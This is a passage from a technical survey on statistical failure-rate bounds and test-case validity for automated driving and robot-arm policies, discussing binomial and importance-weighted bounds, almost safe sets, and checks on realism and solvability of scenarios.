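A failure rate inside one region becomes a rate in use through the law of total probability. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, apply it to automated driving: multiply each region's failure rate by the region's nominal probability and add the results. In the stopped-vehicle example, 1.6 percent of encounters are unsolvable, 4.7 percent lie in the band from 25 to 50 m, and 93.8 percent lie beyond it. The overall failure rate is therefore

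0.016 · 1 + 0.047 · (rate in the band) + 0.938 · (rate beyond the band).

After 300 passes in the band, the middle term is at most 0.047 × 0.99 percent, or just under 0.05 percent. Random testing would need about 6,400 failure-free tests to support the same figure, because only about 300 of them would fall in the band.

| Failures in 300 tests | Bound on the rate in the band | Bound on the band's contribution |
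|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.047% |
| 1 | 1.57% | 0.074% |
| 3 | 2.56% | 0.12% |
| 200 | 71% | 3.3% |

The policy from the sampling example would produce roughly the last row, and its true contribution is 3.1 percent. No real car in this band could achieve the first row. To fail less than 1 percent of the time, a car would have to stop for obstacles 25.4 m away, which leaves it about 0.02 s to react.

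The bound does not cover scenarios outside the band. The unsolvable ones add their 1.6 percent to the crash rate however good the policy is. For scenarios beyond 50 m, the tester needs a separate argument, for example that a car able to stop within 50 m can also stop within 100 m. That argument fails if the car's sensors miss one stopped vehicle in a hundred, and the distant scenarios then add 0.94 percent to the crash rate, 20 times the bound on the band.

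Easier scenarios are not always safer. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, pushed a simulated two-legged robot sideways while it was slowing down. With one of its controllers, the robot stayed upright after a 20-newton push but fell after a 10-newton push.

Without an argument about the distant scenarios, concentrating tests in the band no longer improves the bound. Suppose the tester runs 300 tests in the band and 6,000 beyond it, all without a failure. Each group needs its own bound at 97.5 percent confidence so that both hold together with 95 percent confidence. Their contributions to the overall bound add up to 0.11 percent. If the tester instead drew 6,300 scenarios at random from the whole complement and saw no failure, the bound would be 0.05 percent.

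The bound also depends on an accurate estimate of the band's probability. If the tester estimates it by counting how many of 10,000 random draws fall in the band, the uncertainty in that count raises the bound from 0.047 to about 0.06 percent. More draws would reduce this uncertainty, and they don't require running the policy. Changes in traffic are harder to deal with. Zhao and colleagues point out that new roads and roadworks alter how often each scenario occurs. If short distances became twice as common, the band's contribution to the bound would double even if the test results stayed the same.

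Simulated tests introduce another gap, because the failure rate in simulation may differ from the rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose to certify that the simulator's estimated rate lies within a set margin of the rate estimated on the road, then add this margin to any bound from simulation. In their invented example, 17 near misses in 500 road tests give a 95 percent interval of about 1.8 to 5.0 percent. Adding 50,000 simulated tests, with a margin of 2 percentage points, gives an interval of 0.7 to 5.0 percent with only 90 percent confidence. The simulated tests do not improve the interval because the margin is so wide. Carrying a bound of 0.05 percent over to the road would need a margin of hundredths of a percentage point.

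### Bounding the unsolvable share of a test pool

The binomial bound can also check the boundary from which the tests come. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use it on boundaries learned by DeepReach, the neural-network method described earlier:

1. Choose a level δ and take all states whose learned value is at least δ. This candidate safe set is the complement of the learned backward reachable tube.
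2. Draw N random states from this set by rejection sampling.
3. Start the network's own controller from each state and simulate it to the end of the time horizon.
4. Count the k runs that end in a violation and compute ε from the binomial formula.

With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the candidate set is unsafe. A better controller might have succeeded where the network's own controller failed, so the unsolvable fraction should be no larger than ε and may be smaller.

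Their earlier correction raised the level until no sampled failure remained, so one badly misjudged state could remove a large part of the set. The new method keeps such states and gives a weaker guarantee instead.

They tried it on the three-car problem with β set to 10⁻¹⁶. At that confidence level, 3,684,118 samples without a failure are just enough to certify that 99.999 percent of a set is safe. The largest set that passed this test had a volume of 0.56. Lowering the certified share to 99.974 percent increased the volume by 45 percent, to 0.81.

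In one candidate set, 731 of 3,684,118 samples were failures, so with 90 percent confidence, at least 99.979 percent of the set is safe. With this many samples, reducing β, the allowed probability of a false bound, from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁶ lowers that figure only to about 99.973 percent by the same formula. Such a small β is useful when a tester tries many levels on the same samples and keeps the best one, because each level is another chance to get a false bound. Even with a million levels, the total risk of a false bound would be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

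The 99.974 percent figure means that a test pool of 10,000 scenarios would contain at most 2.6 unsolvable ones on average, provided that the tester samples the whole set in the same way as the check did. Misjudged states tend to lie near the edge, so if the tester samples only a boundary band that holds 5 percent of the set, up to about 0.5 percent of those scenarios could be unsolvable. A separate check inside the band would measure the actual share.

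Accepting a few failures does not help enough when the learned boundary is poor, so Lin and Bansal retrain the network on the simulated outcomes, giving much less weight to errors on the cautious side. At an assured level of 99.99 percent, retraining increased the safe volume from 0.782 to 0.800 for the three vehicles and from 0.334 to 0.366 for a rocket landing. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, retraining produced a safe volume of 0.19 at that level, where the original network had produced no safe set.

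### The dispute over conformal guarantees

Lin and Bansal derive their formula from scenario optimisation and, separately, from *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases to build a set of outcomes that should contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, object to the second derivation. The theorem behind it requires the user to fix the error level before seeing the data, but Lin and Bansal set it to (k + 1)/(N + 1), which depends on k, the number of failures they observed.

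Coppola and Mazo show what goes wrong with an example of two tests. Suppose a policy fails 90 percent of the time, and the tester wants a prediction that is right at least 20 percent of the time. The method predicts "safe or unsafe" if both tests fail and "safe" otherwise. The first prediction is always right, and the second is right only 10 percent of the time. Both tests fail in 81 percent of campaigns, which exceeds the 64 percent confidence that the theorem guarantees. The guarantee holds only because the method gives an uninformative answer often enough. After one pass and one failure, the method predicts "safe", but the theorem does not justify concluding that the failure rate is below 80 percent.

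They recommend ordinary binomial intervals, whose guarantee accounts for k being random. The scenario-optimisation derivation seems open to a similar objection, because *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) links the two fields using a theorem that treats the number of discarded samples as fixed in advance.

The dispute concerns the proof. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, state the binomial result for fresh test samples and an observed k. Their result gives the same formula that Lin and Bansal used, so the numbers, including the 99.974 percent, don't change.

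A tester who still wants to use the conformal route can repair it by replacing β with β/(N + 1), which makes the guarantee hold for every possible k at once. This raises the bound after 300 passes from 1.0 to 2.9 percent. The original practice has continued despite the criticism. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, from November 2025, again sets the level from the observed number of failures.

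### A bound for weighted tests

The binomial formula counts every failure equally, so it does not apply directly when a tester oversamples dangerous scenarios and corrects with importance weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for this case in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. A *viable initial set* contains the starting conditions from which suitable control can meet a given requirement. They begin with a candidate set computed from a simplified model and ask how often runs of a more realistic simulation fail when started inside it.

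The researchers first use a Gaussian process to search the set for failures. They run some tests at random points and the others where the predicted outcome is close to even or very uncertain. They then draw a simple shape with flat sides around the region of predicted failures. For the final tests, they sample a share α from this shape and the rest from the nominal distribution.

Mixing in the nominal distribution keeps the weights under control. At every point, the mixture has at least 1 − α times the nominal density, so no weight can exceed

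W = 1/(1 − α).

In the previous section, when nine tenths of the tests went to the band, a failure outside it had a weight of 9.8, just under the limit of 10. Because of this limit, a search that misses some failures cannot make the estimate arbitrarily unstable.

Let Z be the weight of a test if it fails and 0 if it passes. The average of Z over all tests, Z̄, estimates the failure rate. With S² for the sample variance of Z, the bound is

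failure rate ≤ Z̄ + √(2·S²·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·W·ln(2/β)/(3·(N − 1)).

The printed theorem instead puts the last term under the square root and multiplies the whole root by W, but the proof correctly gives the form above. The proof starts from an inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, which Maurer and Pontil (2009) established in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. Dividing Z by W brings it into that range. Multiplying the result by W then cancels the 1/W in the variance term and leaves a factor of W in the last term.

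The reported results also support the version in the proof. For the quadrotor experiment below, that version gives about 0.0139 if the search located the failures well, which is within rounding and sampling error of the reported 0.0138. The printed version would give about 0.0205.

The first experiment involved a car braking behind another. The candidate set was based on braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car braked at only 3 m/s². Collisions occurred in about 0.845 percent of the set, in a thin region along its edge. If 3 m/s² is the most the car can do, no policy could have avoided these collisions, so they reflect an error in the set's boundary rather than a fault in the driving.

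Dietrich and colleagues found that the gap between their bound and the true rate shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for random tests with the binomial bound shrank roughly as 1/√N. Ten times as many tests would therefore cut the first gap by a factor of about ten and the second by a factor of about three. The faster rate cannot last indefinitely, because some tests always come from the nominal distribution and keep the variance above zero. With enough tests, the square-root term dominates.

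The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state. The quadrotor had to settle above 0.92 m within the first second and stay below 1.5 m throughout a five-second flight. With a million tests, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound from random tests was 0.0143. The true rate, estimated from 100 million runs, was about 0.0137. The weighted bound closed most of the gap between the binomial bound and the true rate, even though the search had missed some failures, but it was only 3 percent lower than the binomial bound.

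Small test campaigns gain nothing from this method. With 300 tests, 95 percent confidence and half the tests aimed at predicted failures, the last term of the bound alone is 5.8 percent, while 300 random tests without a failure would give a bound of 1 percent. Sharper inequalities help a little. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) shows that, for large samples, Maurer and Pontil's 95 percent interval is about 11 percent longer than necessary. At β = 10⁻⁶ the excess is about 2.5 percent.

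### Almost safe sets

So far, a run has counted as a pass if nothing went wrong before it ended, so a car could pass even if it was about to crash. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) address this in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* by also checking whether the car stays inside the set of states that the tester claims are safe.

The 2022 paper by Weng and colleagues defines an *ε-almost safe set* as a set that contains no failure states and that a run started inside it leaves with probability at most ε. To certify one with confidence 1 − β, a tester needs

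N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

runs in a row that stay inside. This is the binomial bound with k = 0. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, N is 917.

If a tester does not know which set to certify, an algorithm can find one. It starts with the whole operating range, divided into cells. When a run fails, the algorithm removes the cells that led to the failure and restarts its count of runs. It stops after the required number of runs without a failure or a change to the set. Each restart gives an unsafe set another chance to pass by luck. After 20 candidate sets, the risk of a false certificate could be as high as 20·β, which is only 0.2 percent here.

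An almost safe set is specific to the behaviour of the other road users in the test. Weng and colleagues measured how much this matters by having five policies drive a lead vehicle on a three-lane road. They tested two decision systems in the other car, a cruise control that could only brake and a system that could also change lanes. The table gives the share of 1,000 random starts that ended in a collision.

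| Lead vehicle's policy | Braking only | Braking and lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Brakes to a stop | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Cuts in, then brakes (based on test standards) | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Predicts the car's path and blocks it | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Learned by trial and reward | 41.0% | 40.7% |

The learned policy is clearly the hardest opponent by failure rate, but a car that was safe against it was not always safe against the others. For the system that could change lanes, 7 percent of the operating range was almost safe against the learned policy but not against the scripted cut-in. The reverse was true of 31.5 percent.

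In one such case, the lead vehicle started 10 m ahead in the next lane at 20 m/s, while the tested car was travelling at 5 m/s. Under the learned policy, the lead vehicle cut in and braked at once, and the tested car stopped in time. Under the scripted policy, the lead vehicle waited longer before cutting in and caused a collision. A bound obtained against the learned policy would therefore not apply to the scripted one, even though the scripted one causes fewer than half as many collisions overall.

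Weng and colleagues also prove that no order of testing is best for every system. If every possible response of the tested system is equally likely, all ways of choosing tests from the same set of options find failures equally fast on average. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real cars, which obey physics and traffic rules. They still found a milder version of the problem with two controllers for a two-legged robot. One controller was most vulnerable to pushes from the rear left and the other to pushes from a different direction, so a test that quickly found failures in one was slow to find them in the other.

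The five collision rates count avoidable and unavoidable crashes together. The starting conditions covered gaps from 0 to 50 m and speeds up to 25 m/s, including some where the tested car was closing too fast to stop. Collisions occurred even when the lead vehicle kept a constant speed, and a fast car starting a few metres behind a slow one may have been unable to avoid a crash.

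## Checking that the test cases are valid and realistic

A bound on the failure rate is only as good as the test cases behind it. Before trusting the results, the tester can put five questions to the finished set:

| Question | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| Is the starting state physically sound? | Objects move or the simulator reports an error before the policy acts |
| Did the policy meet the intended danger? | Many runs end before the danger arises |
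| Could the case happen in use? | Conditions common in real accidents are missing from the set |
| Is the case hard for other policies? | Only the policy used to build the set fails |
| Could a policy with the same sensors pass? | The reference policy passes only when it knows things the sensors cannot detect |

### Starting states that fail by themselves

If two objects overlap at the start of a simulation, the physics software may fling them apart before the robot has moved. Such a case is unsolvable for reasons unrelated to the task. As with the unavoidable set, the tester must identify these cases without relying on the tested policy's failures.

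In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used such a check on a simulated robot arm that moves books, mugs and bottles. They mainly studied how to train the robot to recover from its own mistakes, but they also measured how well each trained version did the tasks from the beginning. For this measurement they drew 500 starting states, ten for each of 50 task settings, and fixed the validity rules before the evaluation. A start was invalid if objects overlapped by more than 2 mm, if the simulator threw an object out of place, or if a monitor reported a physics error while the robot was still waiting. Of the 500 starts, 437 passed.

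The rules missed some bad starts. From several of the 437, every version of the policy hit a physics error within its first few steps. Li and colleagues then replayed all the starts without a policy and kept the robot still for 20 more steps (one second). This check flagged 51 starts as unstable, and no tested policy had succeeded from any of them.

The main results still include the 51 unstable starts, which avoids changing the rules after seeing the outcomes. The original policy succeeded from 192 starts, and a version trained only on human corrections succeeded from 61. These are 44 and 14 percent of all 437 starts, or 50 and 16 percent of the 386 stable ones. Including the unstable starts lowered both scores and narrowed the gap between the policies from 34 to 30 percentage points.

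Unstable starts can also outnumber real failures. When Li and colleagues collected failures for training and testing, 2,559 of their 11,190 runs had an unstable start and 2,017 were real failures. They counted the runs with unstable starts as neither successes nor failures.

A stable start may still be unsolvable, so a human operator also tested 240 of the failures. The operator took control of the robot at ten moments around each mistake and completed the task from all ten, sometimes after several attempts, which shows that the robot could physically have recovered.

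### Runs that never reach the danger

If a car stalls before a bend, it never reaches the vehicle stopped beyond the bend. A tester who records only collisions would count this run as a pass, even though it didn't test the car's braking.

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two policies on a simulated two-armed robot by introducing eight kinds of fault, such as hiding an object from the cameras or delaying one arm. For each run, they checked separately whether the fault had taken effect, whether the policy then encountered the intended danger, and whether it broke a safety rule.

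The fault took effect in all 1,600 runs that had one. The policy broke a safety rule in 699 runs and met the danger without breaking one in 531. In the other 370, it failed the task without breaking a safety rule or meeting the intended danger. The violation rate is 44 percent if those 370 runs count as safe and 67 percent if they count as unsafe. Among the 1,230 runs where the policy met the danger, the rate is 57 percent.

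| Fault | Runs | Met the danger | Broke a safety rule | Share of all runs | Share of runs that met the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target hidden from the cameras | 200 | 150 | 85 | 43% | 57% |
| Object moved | 200 | 116 | 68 | 34% | 59% |
| Friction changed | 200 | 166 | 68 | 34% | 41% |
| Gripper command overridden | 200 | 103 | 76 | 38% | 74% |
| Object released too early in a handover | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
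| All eight faults | 1,600 | 1,230 | 699 | 44% | 57% |

Across all runs, hiding the target caused more violations than overriding the gripper. But among runs where the danger arose, overriding the gripper was clearly worse. It caused fewer violations overall only because the policy often failed before the danger arose.

Tian and colleagues also repeated each of the 1,600 runs with a version of the fault that changed nothing. None of these controls produced a safety violation. A violation would have meant that either the detector was wrong or the danger did not come from the fault. Exact replays reproduced the original behaviour every time.

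Task success cannot replace a safety metric. In a separate comparison, the robot broke a safety rule before completing the task in 82 of 515 valid runs.

Exposure matters even more when the tester compares policies. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the number of violations by the number of events that could have led to one, such as picking up an object. For example, if one robot drops two of the ten objects it picks up and another drops one of two, the second has fewer violations but a higher violation rate, 50% compared with 20%.

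This correction goes too far if it discards runs in which the policy prevented the danger. A car that slows down before a blind bend may never get into an emergency, and discarding that run would deny a careful policy credit for one of its best results. The tester should leave out only runs that ended early for unrelated reasons, such as a stall.

### Solvable does not mean likely

The stopped vehicle in the running example could be the last in a traffic queue, or its driver could have reversed up the motorway. Braking distance is the same in both cases, so a solvability check gives the same result for both. A limit on how rare a scenario may be, like the one for foreseeable collisions, could exclude the reversing case.

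According to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), many studies judge realism by how closely the generated cases resemble reference data. The result then depends on which reference data and features the tester chooses.

*Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compared 282 real crashes with 1,049 simulated ones. Companies testing self-driving cars had reported the real crashes to the California authorities. The simulated crashes came from DeepScenario, a public collection based on a map of San Francisco. The two sets had five attributes in common: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

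| Attribute | Real crashes | Simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The distributions clearly differ, mostly because DeepScenario gave each of its two kinds of weather and two kinds of lighting about equal time. But the real crashes are an unreliable guide to how often each condition occurs in use. Only 5 percent of them happened in rain, although it rained on 19 percent of days in San Francisco in 2023. The companies may have tested less in the rain, but their reports don't include when the cars drove.

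If a test set has too much rain, importance weights can correct for it, as long as the tester knows how often it rains in deployment. Missing conditions are a worse problem, because no weight can make up for a case that was never run. Of the real crashes, 12 happened at dusk or dawn and three in fog, and DeepScenario included neither condition.

Song and colleagues also measured the distance between individual crashes. They turned each crash into a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every option that applied, so two crashes that differ in one attribute are √2, or about 1.4, apart. They then compressed the lists to six dimensions. By this measure the simulated crashes looked very realistic. Of the 24 distinct simulated crashes, 17 had an identical real counterpart. The average distance from a simulated crash to the nearest real one was 0.17, compared with 0.68 from a real crash to its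 nearest real neighbour.

The small number of settings probably explains the odd result that simulated crashes appeared to resemble real crashes more than real crashes resemble each other. DeepScenario used two kinds of weather and two of lighting, the weather determined the road surface, and six types of collision occurred. The collection contains all 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 possible combinations. Any generator with the same settings and collision types would get the same distances, however strangely its vehicles moved. Song and colleagues acknowledge that five attributes are too few and recommend adding the vehicles' movements and relative positions.

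### Why matching speeds and accelerations is not enough

Many generators are judged on movement alone. *AnchorDrive* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the speeds and accelerations in generated traffic with those in recordings. For two samples of the same size, this means sorting both and averaging the differences between values of equal rank. The paper pools the tested car's speeds with the attacking vehicle's, and does the same for their accelerations.

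Pooled data don't show which vehicle did what. Suppose the front car in a recording drives at 20 m/s and the rear car at 10 m/s, so the gap grows. In the generated version the speeds are swapped, and the rear car closes in at 10 m/s. The pooled speeds are identical and both distances are zero, although one scenario is harmless and the other may end in a crash. *AnchorDrive* also counts vehicles that leave the road or hit something other than their target, but neither check would detect the swap.

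*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a Waymo benchmark for simulated traffic that also compares how close vehicles come to other objects, how often they collide, and their time to collision. These measures would distinguish the two scenarios above.

A close match with ordinary driving can be a bad sign, since dangerous situations involve unusual movements. *How corner is a corner case?* (2026) presents a generator that produces motorway traffic at a requested percentile, from unusually slow to unusually fast. The median speed rose from 25.2 m/s at the 10th percentile to 29.8 m/s at the 90th, and the generated traffic differed most from the recordings at the two extremes. Rare cases should differ in this way, since a generator that matched the average at every setting would not be producing the requested percentiles.

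Recordings of dangerous situations are therefore a better reference than recordings of ordinary traffic. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) uses about 500 real 20-second recordings of such situations and sets a fifth of them aside for evaluation. About a hundred recordings are enough to check whether the generated movements are broadly plausible, but too few to estimate how common each kind of danger is.

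Realistic movement also doesn't guarantee that a case is solvable. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), the attacking vehicle's speeds and accelerations stayed about as close to normal driving as those of an earlier generator, but at junctions, braking alone could not prevent the collision. SaFeR limits the attacker to likely moves, but still needed a separate constraint to leave the tested car a way to avoid a collision.

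### Are the cases hard for everyone?

A search that attacks one policy finds cases that exploit that policy's weaknesses. These cases may be easy for a second policy, and a ranking based on them would then favour that second policy.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, examined how much the hard cases for different driving systems overlap. They ran five planners (the components that choose the car's path) on a public benchmark and counted a score of zero as a failure. The failures of any two planners overlapped by only 17 to 44 percent.

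The paper then compares two planners, Poutine and RAP, on 151 difficult scenes recorded by Waymo, using three measures of failure. The first is the distance between the planner's path and the human driver's over five seconds. The second is a score based on human ratings of several possible paths. For the third, people judged whether the planner's path added a danger that the human driver's did not.

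| Measure | Hard for Poutine | Hard for RAP | Hard for both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path, worst 10% | 16 | 16 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Rating score, worst 10% | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Added danger | 80 | 63 | 46 | 33 |

Sun and colleagues report overlaps of 56, 25 and 73 percent and conclude that judging added danger is the most reliable way to find shared hard cases. But the 73 percent is the share of RAP's hard scenes, and the share of Poutine's is only 57.5 percent. More importantly, two large sets overlap a good deal by chance. The last column of the table gives the number of shared scenes expected if each planner's hard scenes were drawn at random from the 151. If the researchers left out scenes that people could not judge, the chance figure for added danger would be higher than 33.

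The distance measure finds over five times as many shared scenes as chance would, while the added-danger measure finds only 1.4 times as many. The study shows that some scenes are hard for both planners, but not that human judgments of danger are the best way to find them. Sun and colleagues note that the other two measures reach similar overlaps once they classify half of all scenes as hard.

Training results also suggest that weaknesses differ between planners. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes attacks on two planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. DiffusionDrive was mostly vulnerable to vehicles cutting in, while the attacks on SparseDrive also included many head-on threats and braking vehicles. Training DiffusionDrive on its own hard scenes lowered its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, but training it on SparseDrive's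 hard scenes lowered the rate by only 6.7 points.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Betten and colleagues' Atari cases remained hard for policies that weren't used to choose them. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) kept the adversary fixed and replaced the planner it had trained against with other planners. A check based on a driver model still attributed responsibility to the tested planner in 86 to 88 percent of cases, and at most 0.04 percent of cases were infeasible. The cases therefore stayed fair, but they may not have stayed equally hard.

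How much overlap a test needs depends on its purpose. A failure that only one policy makes is still a real fault that the policy's developers will want to know about. To rank policies, the tester should build cases against every policy in the comparison, or against policies outside it.

### What the policy could have known

A case can pass all these checks and still be unfair if solving it depends on something the policy's sensors could not detect, like the child behind the van. Many methods for proving that a case is solvable use perfect knowledge, so they would miss this.

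The tester can answer this objection by giving the reference policy the same observations as the tested one. If the reference policy passes, the sensors provided enough information to pass. In ROBOGATE, a controller that used only the cameras could have served as this reference.

Another option is to require a response only once the danger is visible. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses test cases in which a collision is avoidable and the car must brake once it can observe the attack. Two learned planners still failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on these cases than on the original versions of the same scenes. Almost all the added failures were collisions for which the planner was at fault, so test cases can be hard without relying on hidden information.

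Even if the reference policy receives the same observations as the policy being tested, a single pass may not show that a scenario is solvable. A policy that happened to swerve just before the child appeared would pass. But because it can't distinguish scenes with identical observations, it would also swerve in every scene that looked the same up to that moment, including those with no child and an oncoming lorry. Solvability with limited sensors therefore depends on the whole group of scenarios that look alike, so testers should run the reference policy on several of them.

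Hidden information doesn't always excuse a crash either. Suppose the child steps out 15 m ahead. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If it had slowed to 12 m/s when it saw the van, it would need only 14.4 m, assuming it reacted instantly, and could stop in time. This policy works whether or not a child is there, but the car has to slow down for every parked van. Whether it should do so depends on what counts as acceptable driving, which can't be determined from physics or sensor data.

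Scenes with obvious uncertainty about the future are best reported separately, as tests of caution. Sun and colleagues removed them before comparing planners. That makes the judgments more consistent, but evaluators would not notice if a policy drove too fast past parked vans.

Robots that follow instructions face the same problem. In one of Tian and colleagues' tests, the original instruction was to put a container on a plate, and the fault swapped the two objects. The safety rule still required the container to end up on the plate. A robot that followed the altered instruction exactly would probably have broken the rule, and nothing in that instruction could have revealed the error.
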